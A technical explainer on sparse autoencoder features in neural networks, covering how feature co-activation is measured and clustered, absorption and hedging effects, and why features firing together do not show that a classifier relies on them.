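# Co-activating sparse autoencoder features and the information a classifier uses

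## From firing together to being used: the inference in question

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages, called layers. Between two layers, the state of the network is a list of numbers, called the activation vector. We usually can't tell why a network put a picture in one class rather than another by reading this list directly, because a single number in it may be high for several unrelated kinds of input. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the network represents more properties of its inputs than there are numbers in the list, and that each property has its own direction in the space of activation vectors, with the directions overlapping.

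A sparse autoencoder is a small second network used to separate those directions. Researchers train it on the first network's activation vectors, leaving the first network unchanged. It rewrites each vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given input. Each place in the list is a feature. Researchers look at the inputs on which a feature is high and give it a name, such as "wheel" or "French text", which is a hypothesis about what the feature stands for. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a feature, which is a number that a network computes, from a concept, which is a quality, described in words, that an input may or may not have.

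It is natural to group features that are high on the same inputs. For example, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) sorts the features of one autoencoder into 814 clusters using only which text samples each feature fired on. This is harmless as a way to browse thousands of features. But it is an inference to conclude that features which fire together carry the same information, and that the network's classification depends on that information.

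### How a sparse autoencoder works

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the usual equations. Let x be an activation vector. The encoder computes a code z, which has many more coordinates than x:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here E is a matrix, b and c are vectors of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The coordinate zᵢ is the activation of feature i on this input, and the feature fires when zᵢ is above zero (some researchers set a higher threshold). The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the code:

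x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, usually of length 1. The product zᵢdᵢ is the feature's contribution, the vector it adds to the layer on this input. The encoder determines when a feature fires, and the decoder determines what its firing adds to the layer. A list of the inputs on which a feature fires therefore describes only the encoder's role.

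The rebuilt vector x̂ never quite matches the original x, and the difference, e = x − x̂, is the reconstruction error. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and the error came to between 1 and 15% of the variance of the activations. The error is part of the network's original activations, so a classifier may depend on it. For this reason, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, add e back whenever they edit a feature, so that the later layers receive the original vector with only that feature's contribution changed. Setting zᵢ to zero then subtracts zᵢdᵢ from x.

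Training adjusts the matrices to minimise, on average over a large stock of activation vectors, the quantity

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second grows with the total activation, so minimising it pushes most coordinates to zero. The constant λ sets the strength of this push, which also shrinks the activations that should stay large. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with TopK, a variant that keeps the k largest values of E(x − b), sets the rest to zero, and trains on the first term alone. With k = 64, at most 64 features fire on any input, so a feature can be set to zero because 64 others have larger values.

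### A feature is a product of training

That objective has no term for concepts, classes or what the later layers do with x. Many different sets of directions can reconstruct the activations with few active features at a time, and training finds one of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same feature in the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared. They suggest treating the result as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model uses.

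The figure varies considerably with the set-up, and larger dictionaries (full sets of features) overlap less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the older model GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. The features that almost never reappeared mattered little for reconstruction or for predicting the next word, and together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run. This suggests that the region is a property of the network, although how an autoencoder divides it into single features depends partly on chance.

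The features that most affect a model's predictions may not recur when the autoencoder is retrained. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much a model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In five language models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match in another run, against 19 to 27 for 50 features picked at random. They trace this to a few very large values in the activations, which put nearly all the variance along one direction. TopK training does not penalize large activations, so each run can build that direction out of a different set of features. Across the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan still found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence, so the two studies do not contradict each other, but researchers usually pick their features from the top of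 such a ranking, where few recur.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three between 7 and 9%, almost all of them common ones. More training data helps, but the features improve more slowly than the reconstruction does. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared small training runs on the model Gemma-2-2B with a reference run on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the features strictly matched.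 At 50 million, 29% did.

Whether two features co-activate, meaning that they fire on the same input, depends most directly on the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a schematic case with three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder has six features, one per colour and one per shape, and a blue square makes "blue" and "square" fire together. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, so only "blue square" fires. The network and the picture are the same in both cases, but only the smaller autoencoder has a co-activating pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also points out that training on reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two properties that always occur together in the data.

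Features can still be useful, but "A and B fire together" is a statement about two coordinates of one trained autoencoder, and drawing a conclusion about the network from it requires further argument.

### Three kinds of classifier and one margin

The word "classifier" covers systems that differ in how much computation lies between the features and the decision.

In an image network the last layer is often linear: the score of each class is a weighted sum of the final activation vector, plus a constant. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained an autoencoder at just this point in ResNet-18, a standard image network, using ten classes that include churches and petrol pumps. (His encoder is linear, without the ReLU, so activations there can also be negative.) Let w be the weights of one class and v those of its rival. The decision margin is the score of the first minus the score of the second:

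margin = (w − v)·x + constant

The first class beats this rival when the margin is positive, and it wins outright when its margin against every rival is positive. Substituting the autoencoder's decomposition of x splits the margin into one term per feature, zᵢ(w − v)·dᵢ, plus a term for the reconstruction error. If a feature has an activation of 3 and (w − v)·dᵢ is 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the margin. A feature whose dᵢ is at right angles to w − v adds nothing, however strongly it fires.

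Researchers can treat a language model as a classifier by comparing only two of its possible next words. Marks and colleagues gave Pythia-70M openings such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and took the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses the raw score of "is" minus that of "are". Apart from the sign, the two measures agree on any one input, because the term that turns scores into probabilities is the same for both words and cancels. The sign of this margin shows only which of the two words has the higher score, and some third word may score higher than both. The margin no longer splits into one term per feature, because the layers between the autoencoder and the output are not linear. A feature's effect on the margin can therefore depend on which other features are firing.

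The third kind of classifier is a probe, a small model that a researcher trains on a network's activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) fits logistic regression probes, some on raw activations and some on autoencoder features. The output of a two-class logistic regression is already a margin before it is converted into a probability. A probe shows what information someone can extract from a layer, but the network's own later layers may not extract it. Autoencoder features may also lack some of the information that a probe could extract. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), whose results Peng and colleagues summarise, found that probes trained on features did not outperform probes trained on raw activations in a comparison on 113 text classification tasks. Peng and colleagues attribute this to information lost in reconstruction.

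A probe can also go wrong when two properties occur together in its training data, which bears directly on co-activation. Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession coincided perfectly in those data, so the classifier could use either. On a balanced set, with men and women in both professions, its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession 61.9%.

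### One firing table, four decision rules

A small invented example shows the same difficulty with two features. Of 1,000 images, feature A fires on 200 and feature B on 200, and on 160 images both fire. If the two were unrelated, one would expect about 40 such images. Let A and B each count as 1 when firing and 0 otherwise, which leaves out how strongly they fire, and consider four classifiers:

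- "only A", with margin 2A − 1
- "sum", with margin A + B − 1
- "either", with margin 2·max(A, B) − 1
- "both", with margin 2·A·B − 1

| | Images | Only A | Sum | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B fire | 160 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Only A fires | 40 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Only B fires | 40 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Neither fires | 760 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When A and B both fire, all four margins are +1, so seeing the classifier pick the class on all 160 of those images does not show which rule it uses. The 760 images on which neither fires do not help either. Under "only A", the classifier does not use feature B, yet whether B fires matches the decision on 920 of the 1,000 images.

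In the invented example, only the 80 images on which one feature fires without the other separate the rules (under "sum", the margin on these images is zero, a tie). In a real network, such images are weaker evidence, because an image with A but not B will usually differ from the other images in many further features, any of which could have changed the margin. There are also fewer such images when co-activation is stronger. If A and B had fired on exactly the same 200 images, the four rules would have agreed on the entire set. Researchers can address this by switching off one or both features on an image where both fire and measuring how the margin changes.

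### The inference, step by step

Spelled out, the reasoning from firing to use has four steps, and each can fail for its own reason.

1. A and B fire together. The overlap depends on the threshold for firing and on whether one counts over words, image patches or whole images, and two features that fire often will overlap by chance.
2. So they carry the same information. Two features can fire on the same images and add quite different things to the layer, as a "wheel" feature and a "road" feature might.
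3. That information concerns the class. What A and B have in common may be just as frequent in images of the rival class.
4. So the classifier uses it. A layer can contain information about the class that has no effect on the margin.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe interpretation from firing patterns as correlational rather than mechanistic. The gap they have in mind lies mostly at the fourth step, which can be false of one of the features even when the first three hold, as it is of B under "only A". The fourth step can also be true when the second is false. Under "both", the classifier needs A and B because neither can replace the other. Showing that the two carry different information would therefore refute the second step, but it would not show that the classifier does without either of them.

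## Measuring whether features fire together

Researchers measure co-activation in several ways, and whether two features appear closely linked or unrelated can depend on the measure and on what counts as one input.

### Measures of co-activation

In the invented example, features A and B each fire on 200 of 1,000 images, and both fire on 160. Let N be the number of images, a and b the numbers on which A and B fire, and c the number on which both fire. Four common measures need only these counts:

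- The joint rate is c/N, here 0.16.
- The ratio to chance divides the joint rate by (a/N)(b/N), the rate one would expect of unrelated features. Here it is 0.16/0.04 = 4.
- The Jaccard similarity is c/(a + b − c). Of the 240 images on which at least one of the two fires, both fire on 160, which gives 0.67.
- The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones, (Nc − ab)/√(a(N − a)b(N − b)). Here it is 0.75. Unrelated features have a phi of 0, and features that avoid each other have a negative one.

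Mutual information, a fifth measure, is how much knowing whether A fires reduces uncertainty about whether B fires. *Anatomy of Post-Training* computes it by summing p(x, y)·log[p(x, y)/(p(x)p(y))] over the four cells of the firing table, where p is the share of inputs. It then divides by √(H₁H₂), where the entropies H₁ and H₂ measure how uncertain each feature's firing is. For A and B, this normalised mutual information is 0.24/0.50 = 0.48. The measure is equally high when two features fire on exactly the same inputs and when one fires exactly where the other doesn't, so *ISBC* (2026), which compares binary codes fitted to different text-embedding models, also records the sign of phi.

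These measures diverge for features that fire very often or very rarely. The table below adds three more invented pairs, again on 1,000 images.

| Pair | Each fires on | Both fire on | Joint rate | Ratio to chance | Jaccard | Phi | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 200 and 200 | 160 | 0.16 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Frequent and unrelated | 900 and 900 | 810 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
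| Rare | 2 and 2 | 1 | 0.001 | 250 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Rare inside frequent | 10 and 500 | 10 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Two unrelated features that each fire on 90% of images have a higher Jaccard similarity than A and B, because they often overlap by chance. Real autoencoders contain such features. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes an autoencoder trained on DINOv2, an image network that learned without labels. Three of its features fire across the entire dataset and mark whether a patch lies at the left, right or bottom of the image. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sorts the very frequent features of language models into types, including some that track the position in a sentence or paragraph. A feature that fires this often co-activates with almost every other feature, whatever the other feature represents.

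The ratio is noisy for rare features. The rare pair in the table has a ratio of 250 because both features fired on a single image, and without that image the ratio would be 0. *MetaSAEs* (2026) estimated phi for an autoencoder with 65,536 features on the language model Gemma 2 9B, using 5 million tokens, and warns that the confidence intervals are wide. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 fires about 50 times in such a sample. Two unrelated features this rare would be expected to fire together on 0.0005 tokens. But 65,536 features form more than two billion pairs, so if all of them were this rare and unrelated, about a million pairs would still fire together at least once, each with a ratio to chance of at least 2,000.

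In the last pair in the table, a rare feature fires only when a frequent one does. Jaccard and phi are both low because the frequent feature also fires on 490 other images. The overlap coefficient, which divides c by the smaller of a and b, is 1. Jaccard and phi are more useful for finding features that fire on the same inputs, and the overlap coefficient for finding features that fire on a subset of another's inputs.

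None of these measures depends on how strongly the features fire. Suppose that A and B each have an activation of 1 whenever they fire alone. If A is at 3 and B at 1 on half of the 160 shared images, and A is at 1 and B at 3 on the other half, the correlation of their activations is 0.49. If both are at 3 on half of the shared images and both are at 1 on the rest, the correlation is 0.94. The firing table is the same in both cases, so every value in the first row above is also the same.

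### What counts as one input

A language model has an activation vector for every token, and many image networks have one for every patch, a small square of the image. Researchers can count how often features fire together on single tokens or patches, or they can group these into larger units and count a feature as firing if it fires anywhere in the unit.

Pooling raises the overlap even between unrelated features. If two features each fire on 1% of tokens, independently of each other and of the surrounding text, their Jaccard similarity is about 0.005 on single tokens. In a block of 256 tokens, each feature has a 92% probability of firing at least once, and the Jaccard similarity rises to 0.86. Phi stays at 0 in both cases, which is a good reason to prefer it for large units. *Anatomy of Post-Training* uses a different remedy in one analysis. It records the share of tokens on which a feature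 fires as well as its highest activation, so that a single firing in a long answer has little weight.

Using large units of text also changes what a high score means, even after correcting for chance. Two features fire together on a single token because of something about that token in its context, but two that fire in the same document may be pages apart and share only a topic. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) links features that fire in the same sentence and finds that, in a biology textbook, the links group features by chapter, such as inheritance or the respiratory system.

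With image patches, the opposite error is possible, because a small unit can hide a link between features. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) shows that standard autoencoders often represent neighbouring patches of one region, such as a lawn, with different features. Two "grass" features that cover different patches of a lawn never fire together on a single patch, but they do on the whole image. Neighbouring patches also resemble each other, so a thousand patches from ten images are much weaker evidence than a thousand patches from a thousand images.

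The threshold for firing also affects measured co-activation. In the example with activations of 1 and 3, a threshold of 2 would remove all co-activation from the pair in which one feature is strong when the other is weak, and would make the other pair fire on the same 80 images. A single kind of token can also distort the counts. In Gemma-2-2B, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found strong co-activation that came from the marker at the start of every text, and they left such markers out of their counts for this model. If two features both fire on this marker in 1,000 texts, and each fires alone on 500 other tokens, their Jaccard similarity is 0.5 even though no actual word activates both.

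### From pairs to clusters

To group features by their pair scores, researchers usually draw a graph in which each feature is a point and a line joins any two features whose score exceeds a cutoff. The simplest clusters are the connected components, each made up of a point and every other point reachable from it along the lines. One line is enough to join two groups, so a component can contain many features that never fire together.

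*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) groups features into families, a common pattern in which a general "parent" feature fires with each of several specific "children", but the children rarely fire with one another. In a family with one parent and ten children, the ten parent-child pairs fire together, and the other 45 pairs rarely or never do.

Other methods find groups of features with many lines inside them and few between them. *Anatomy of Post-Training* kept the top 1% of pairs by normalised mutual information, applied one such method (Leiden community detection) and dropped groups of fewer than four features, leaving 814 clusters. These methods are less prone to chaining, but researchers still have to choose how fine the groups should be, so the number of clusters in a published study depends partly on that choice.

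### Clusters in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B

Clarke and colleagues studied such clusters in two language models. For one layer of GPT-2 Small, they used seven autoencoders with 768 to 49,152 features each. They counted co-activation token by token, with a firing threshold of 1.5 in GPT-2 Small, and computed the Jaccard similarity of every pair of features. They then raised the similarity cutoff until the largest connected component had at most 200 features.

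Most features were isolated, and a small fraction formed clusters. Clarke and colleagues conclude that most features are independent, but an isolated feature lacks only strong links and may still have weak ones. When they compared how often pairs of features fired together with what independence would predict, the real counts were more spread out. Some pairs fired together more often than expected, and many less often.

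As the autoencoders became wider, clusters became smaller and included a smaller share of the features. The set-up explains part of this. The number of features that fire on a token levels off at about 30 in GPT-2 Small, so the average feature in a larger dictionary fires less often and has fewer chances to fire alongside another. The limit of 200 features is also a quarter of the smallest dictionary but less than half a percent of the largest, so the cutoffs are not comparable. Clarke and colleagues also found fewer pairs above the chance level in wider autoencoders. This is better evidence that co-activation falls with width, because the chance level accounts for how often each feature fires. It also fits the blue square example, where a larger dictionary had one feature for the combination.

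Co-activating features can be related in different ways. One cluster, in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. A feature for "one of" fires in all of these phrases. Others fire for "some of" and for "all of", and when those two fire together the text tends to have an intermediate quantity, such as "most of". The phrase is closer to "many of" when the "some of" feature is stronger, and closer to "almost all of" when the "all of" feature is stronger. Placing a phrase on this scale requires both activations, so the two features are not duplicates. In a sparser autoencoder for the same layer, with 22 features firing per token on average instead of about 80, a similar cluster had more sharply separated categories, so the blending may depend partly on the autoencoder.

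A cluster of five features in GPT-2 Small fires mostly on the word "how". Its features distinguish questions ("How did you guys meet?") from statements of degree ("how difficult this issue is") and of manner. On ambiguous phrases, such as "how I train you", several of them fire at moderate strength. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the features represent different, competing readings and fire together when there is uncertainty between them. This interpretation is based on reading examples that fall between the clear cases, and it would be stronger if people had also rated how ambiguous those phrases are.

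In a third cluster, from the first layer of GPT-2 Small, seven features each fire on one day of the week, and an eighth fires together with them. The eighth feature links the "Monday" and "Friday" features, which do not fire on the same token. Viewed alone, it looks like another feature for "Tuesday", so a label based on its strongest examples would miss that, when it fires with a day's feature, it marks a day written without a space before it.

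Clusters can also lack obvious members. In Gemma-2-2B, one cluster contains the number words from "two" to "ten" but not "one", although the autoencoder has a feature that fires most strongly on "one". A cluster of months in GPT-2 Small lacks "May", whose feature is isolated. So two features can be related in meaning even if their co-activation score is low. This may be a side effect of training, in which a feature stops firing where another has taken over its role. It is hard to tell how typical these cases are, because Clarke and colleagues searched for clusters they could interpret. They found the clusters in Gemma-2-2B generally less interpretable than those in GPT-2 Small.

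### Co-occurrence in documents and decoder directions

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) examined whether features that fire together also have similar decoder directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features in layer 12 had an activation above 1 at some point in each block of 256 tokens. They scored pairs of features with five measures: Jaccard, phi, the overlap coefficient, the Dice score (2c/(a + b), or 0.8 for A and B) and simple matching. Simple matching, the share of inputs on which both features fire or neither does, is a poor guide for rare features. For example, two features that each fire on two of 1,000 images, and never on the same one, still match on 996.

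They then divided the features into a set number of groups by these scores. With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split into one group most active on short messages and dialogue and another most active on scientific papers.

Li and colleagues compared these groups with the decoder by clustering the same features again, using only the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's co-activation group from its direction. Phi gave the closest match on both tests. The agreement between the two clusterings was 954 standard deviations above the agreement with shuffled labels, and the classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above its accuracy on random directions. These results rule out chance, but they don't show that the match is close, because with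 16,000 features even a loose relationship lies far outside the range that shuffling produces. The relationship is also between broad groups, and two features in the code group may have quite different directions.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* found a much weaker relationship in images. In its autoencoder for DINOv2, co-activation and the similarity of decoder directions had a correlation of 0.28, so one accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. The co-activation scores also formed no clear clusters. According to the study, some positive correlation may be unavoidable. Multiplying each pair's co-activation (the sum of zᵢzⱼ over all inputs) by the dot product of its decoder directions, then adding the results for all pairs, gives the total squared length of the reconstructed activations without the constant b. This total can't be negative, whatever the network has learned.

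Co-activation also depends on the type of autoencoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) trained four types on the same DINOv2 activations, and co-activation was widespread in three but limited to particular pairs of features in the fourth. The relationship between features' directions and their activations is tightest when the directions are already close. Leask and colleagues compared features across two autoencoders for GPT-2 and found that, where the cosine similarity of two decoder directions was above 0.5, it accounted for 87% of the variation in how similar their activations were. This supports inferring similar firing from similar directions. People usually use co-activation to infer similar directions from similar firing, for which the evidence is much weaker.

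### Four clusters in a driving model

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, applied clustering to a network that outputs a decision. Their planner takes a front-camera image, the car's recent motion and a route intent ("straight", "left" or "right"). It proposes 50 trajectories, scores them and picks one. The autoencoder has 384 features and sits just before the step that generates the trajectories. Each scene has one activation vector, so the scene is the unit of counting.

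Gagvani and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, in 106,360 scenes. They dropped 125 features that fired on fewer than 0.5% of scenes and one that fired on more than half, which left 258. They then linked features with a phi of at least a given cutoff and kept connected components of three or more. The result depends heavily on that cutoff:

| Cutoff | Clusters | Features in each |
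|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 238 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 64, 36, 34, 27 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 43, 29, 27, 23, 3, 3 |

The links that form the single component at 0.20 are weak but real. With this many scenes, the phi of two unrelated features would typically be within about 0.003 of zero if the scenes were independent. These weak links form chains that join features for different driving situations, so the cutoff sets the level of detail. Gagvani and colleagues chose 0.35 because the four clusters made sense and it kept more features than 0.40. The grouping has some support beyond that choice. A method that needs no cutoff put 94.3% of the features in the same groups, and smaller versions of the four clusters remain at 0.40.

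The four clusters correspond to slow straight driving, left turns, fast straight driving and right turns. To measure the match, Gagvani and colleagues assigned each scene to the cluster with the highest average activation and gave each cluster the intent most common among its scenes. This recovered the route intent in 98.3% of scenes overall, and in 99.8% of "straight" scenes, 92.9% of "left" scenes and 86.4% of "right" scenes. It follows that roughly 78 to 89% of scenes were "straight", so always answering "straight" would have been right that often. The accuracy on turns is therefore more informative, and it is still high.

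But route intent is one of the planner's inputs, so the network did not have to infer it from the image. The clusters show that intent is still represented shortly before the planner generates its trajectories, but not how the planner uses it there. Speed, which separates the two clusters for straight driving, is also available from the recent motion that the planner receives. In another test, Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images with every combination of three intents and two motion histories. Intent, motion history and the interaction between them accounted for 67% of the variance in the features. The image accounted for 14.3% directly and for another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The features carry visual information, but the clusters mostly reflect the intent and motion history given to the planner. Testing whether the planner depends on a cluster requires an intervention,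 like those in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* on groups of features for countries and relations.

### How stable a set of active features is

A co-activation score averages over many inputs, so it could hide shifts in the set of active features when the wording changes slightly. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with controlled changes of meaning. They started from a sentence such as "This is a shovel", added up to five adjectives before the noun, one at a time, and recorded which features fired on the noun at each step. Since a yellow shovel is still a shovel, one might expect the features of "shovel" to keep firing while features for "yellow" join them.

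In 200 such series, typically between 20 and 60% of the features that fired on the bare noun no longer fired once adjectives were added. The losses grew with the number of adjectives and often with the depth of the layer. Some loss is inevitable in TopK autoencoders because they fix the number of active features, but Bolik and colleagues also found losses in autoencoders that do not. In artificial data built from known directions, sufficiently wide autoencoders represented a combination with close to the union of the features for its parts, as expected.

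In the middle layers of the small model Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost features had fired at an earlier layer when a single adjective was added. At the layer where these features stopped firing, around 80% of them had an input close to zero on the noun, and few had a strongly negative one. Many therefore seem to have fallen below the firing threshold without being strongly suppressed. Counting which features fire cannot distinguish this from active suppression.

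Overlap between sets of active features also failed to match human judgements of similarity within a category. Bolik and colleagues computed the Jaccard similarity between the features for a category, such as "bird", and those for each of its members, then compared the resulting ranking of members with people's judgements of how typical each one is. For most categories the correlation was near zero. The feature sets were somewhat better at separating one category from another, but no better than the raw activations.

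Pairs of features are less stable than single features. If 40% of a noun's features drop out when an adjective is added, each independently, only 36% of the pairs that fired together on the bare noun still do. A score computed on short captions may therefore differ considerably from one computed on detailed descriptions of the same objects, even with the same network and autoencoder.

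## Why features fire together, and why related features may not

Suppose features A and B fire together on 100 inputs and at least one of them fires on 300, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.33. They may fire together because A stands for wheels and B for roads, which often appear in the same photographs. Or A may stand for "bird" and B for "owl", a special case that makes up a third of A's inputs. A and B may also represent neighbouring positions on one scale, or they may be unrelated except that both respond to the marker at the start of every text. Or the autoencoder may have learned two similar features that its encoder doesn't distinguish. The score is the same in each case, so finding the cause requires further observation.

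### Concepts that occur together in the data

Even if an autoencoder perfectly recovers "wheel" and "road" as separate features, they will still fire together because people photograph cars on roads. To test this explanation, researchers need images that show one concept without the other, such as bicycles in a workshop and empty roads. If the features match their labels, only one of the two will fire on each image. If the "road" feature still fires in the workshop, either its label is wrong or the overlap has another cause.

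However, separated images can't undo what happened in training. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that when two features fire on the same inputs with the same strength, a single feature pointing along the sum of their decoder directions can replace both. The reconstruction stays the same and the total activation usually falls. For example, suppose all decoder directions have length 1. Two features at right angles, each with an activation of 1, add 2 to the sparsity penalty. The sum of their directions has length √2, so a single feature needs an activation of only about 1.41.

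Training therefore tends to merge two concepts that always occur together into one feature, which leaves no pair of features to co-activate, whereas two concepts that overlap on half of their inputs can appear as two co-activating features. To find out whether a feature combines two concepts, researchers would have to train a new autoencoder on data in which each concept also occurs alone.

### Absorption: a general concept and its special case

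Training often stops a "bird" feature and an "owl" feature from firing together, even though every owl is a bird. Without this effect, the firing table would be lopsided, with many inputs on which only "bird" fires and none on which only "owl" does. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call the effect absorption and demonstrate it with artificial data.

Chanin and colleagues gave each of four concepts its own direction of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space, all at right angles to one another. Each activation vector was the sum of the directions of the concepts present. One concept, the parent, was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. An autoencoder with four features and a sparsity penalty recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently. The researchers then made one of the rarer concepts, the child, occur only with the parent,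 still in 5% of inputs. The child's feature now had a decoder direction that combined parent and child, and the parent's feature fired only when the parent was present without the child.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Let p and c be the directions of parent and child, and let δ be a number between 0 and 1 that sets the degree of absorption:

- The parent's feature has encoder weights p − δc and decoder direction p.
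- The child's feature has encoder weights c and decoder direction c + δp.

When only the parent is present, x = p. The parent's feature has activation 1, the child's has activation 0, and the decoder returns p. When both are present, x = p + c. The parent's feature has activation (p − δc)·(p + c) = 1 − δ, the child's has activation 1, and the decoder returns (1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c.

Reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ, so differences in the loss depend only on the penalty. The total activation is 1 in the 20% of inputs where the parent occurs alone, and 2 − δ in the 5% where both occur. The average is therefore 0.20 + 0.05(2 − δ), which falls from 0.30 without absorption (δ = 0) to 0.25 with full absorption (δ = 1). The proof exaggerates this reduction by letting the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1. With directions of length 1, the child's feature has an activation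 of 1.41 under full absorption, still below the total of 2 for separate features.

In these data, the presence of the parent and the presence of the child have a phi of 0.40. Under full absorption, their features never fire together and have a phi of −0.11. If absorption is slightly incomplete, the parent's feature still fires very weakly on every input with the child. With a firing threshold of zero, those weak activations count as firing and phi returns to 0.40, so a tiny activation can change the sign of the score.

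Such weak firing is to be expected in practice. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the parent concept vary, the parent's feature had an activation of 0.22 when both concepts were at full strength, and did not fire when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. Absorption was weaker when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. The parent's feature then fell only from 1 to 0.67 when the child was present. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no sparsity penalty and instead limits the average number of features that fire. Under that limit, representing two concepts with one feature lets another feature fire, which improves the reconstruction.

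The same thing happens in real language models. One autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B has a feature that fires on most tokens beginning with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. Chanin and colleagues trained a probe to find the direction for "starts with S". The decoder direction of the "short" feature matched it only about a fifth as closely as the main feature's did, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting the "short" feature to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for S when it was asked for the word's first letter. This effect disappeared if the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the feature's contribution. The model was therefore using the first letter of "short", even though the feature that seemed to represent that letter did not fire.

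In one study, absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and there was more of it in wider and sparser ones. To look for absorption, researchers can train a probe for the general concept, collect inputs where the probe detects the concept but the concept's feature does not fire, and measure how much the active features contribute along the probe's direction.

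### Hedging: correlated concepts and too few features

Absorption occurs when both concepts have features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied autoencoders with fewer features than concepts. They built activations from two concepts, the first present in 25% of inputs, and trained an autoencoder with a single feature. They varied how often the second concept occurred with and without the first.

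| Relation of the second concept to the first | Probability when the first is present | Probability when the first is absent | What the single feature learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | The first concept |
| Special case | 0.2 | 0 | The first plus some of the second |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | The first plus some of the second, if the penalty is weak |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | The first minus some of the second |

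The squared reconstruction error explains this pattern. A feature that fires exactly when the first concept is present reduces the error most if it adds the difference between the average activation vector with that concept and the average without it, while the constant b covers the rest. This difference is the first concept's direction plus a multiple of the second's, equal to the gap between the two probabilities. For the four rows of the table, the multiple is 0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1.

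A stronger penalty corrects the mixing in only one of these cases. With the probabilities at 0.2 and 0.1, a penalty coefficient of 0.001 left the concepts mixed, while a coefficient of 0.1 produced a feature for the first concept alone. A mixed feature also fires when the second concept occurs by itself, which adds to the penalty. When the second concept is a special case of the first, it never occurs by itself, so mixing causes no extra firing. When the concepts are negatively correlated, mixing makes the feature fire less, if anything. With two features instead of one, the autoencoder recovered both concepts in the positively and negatively correlated set-ups.

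Hedging hides concepts from a firing table, because a concept without its own feature has no row or column there. Hedging could also make features look more closely related than they are. If a missing concept is correlated with several concepts that have features, each of those features may include part of it, which would make their decoder directions more similar.

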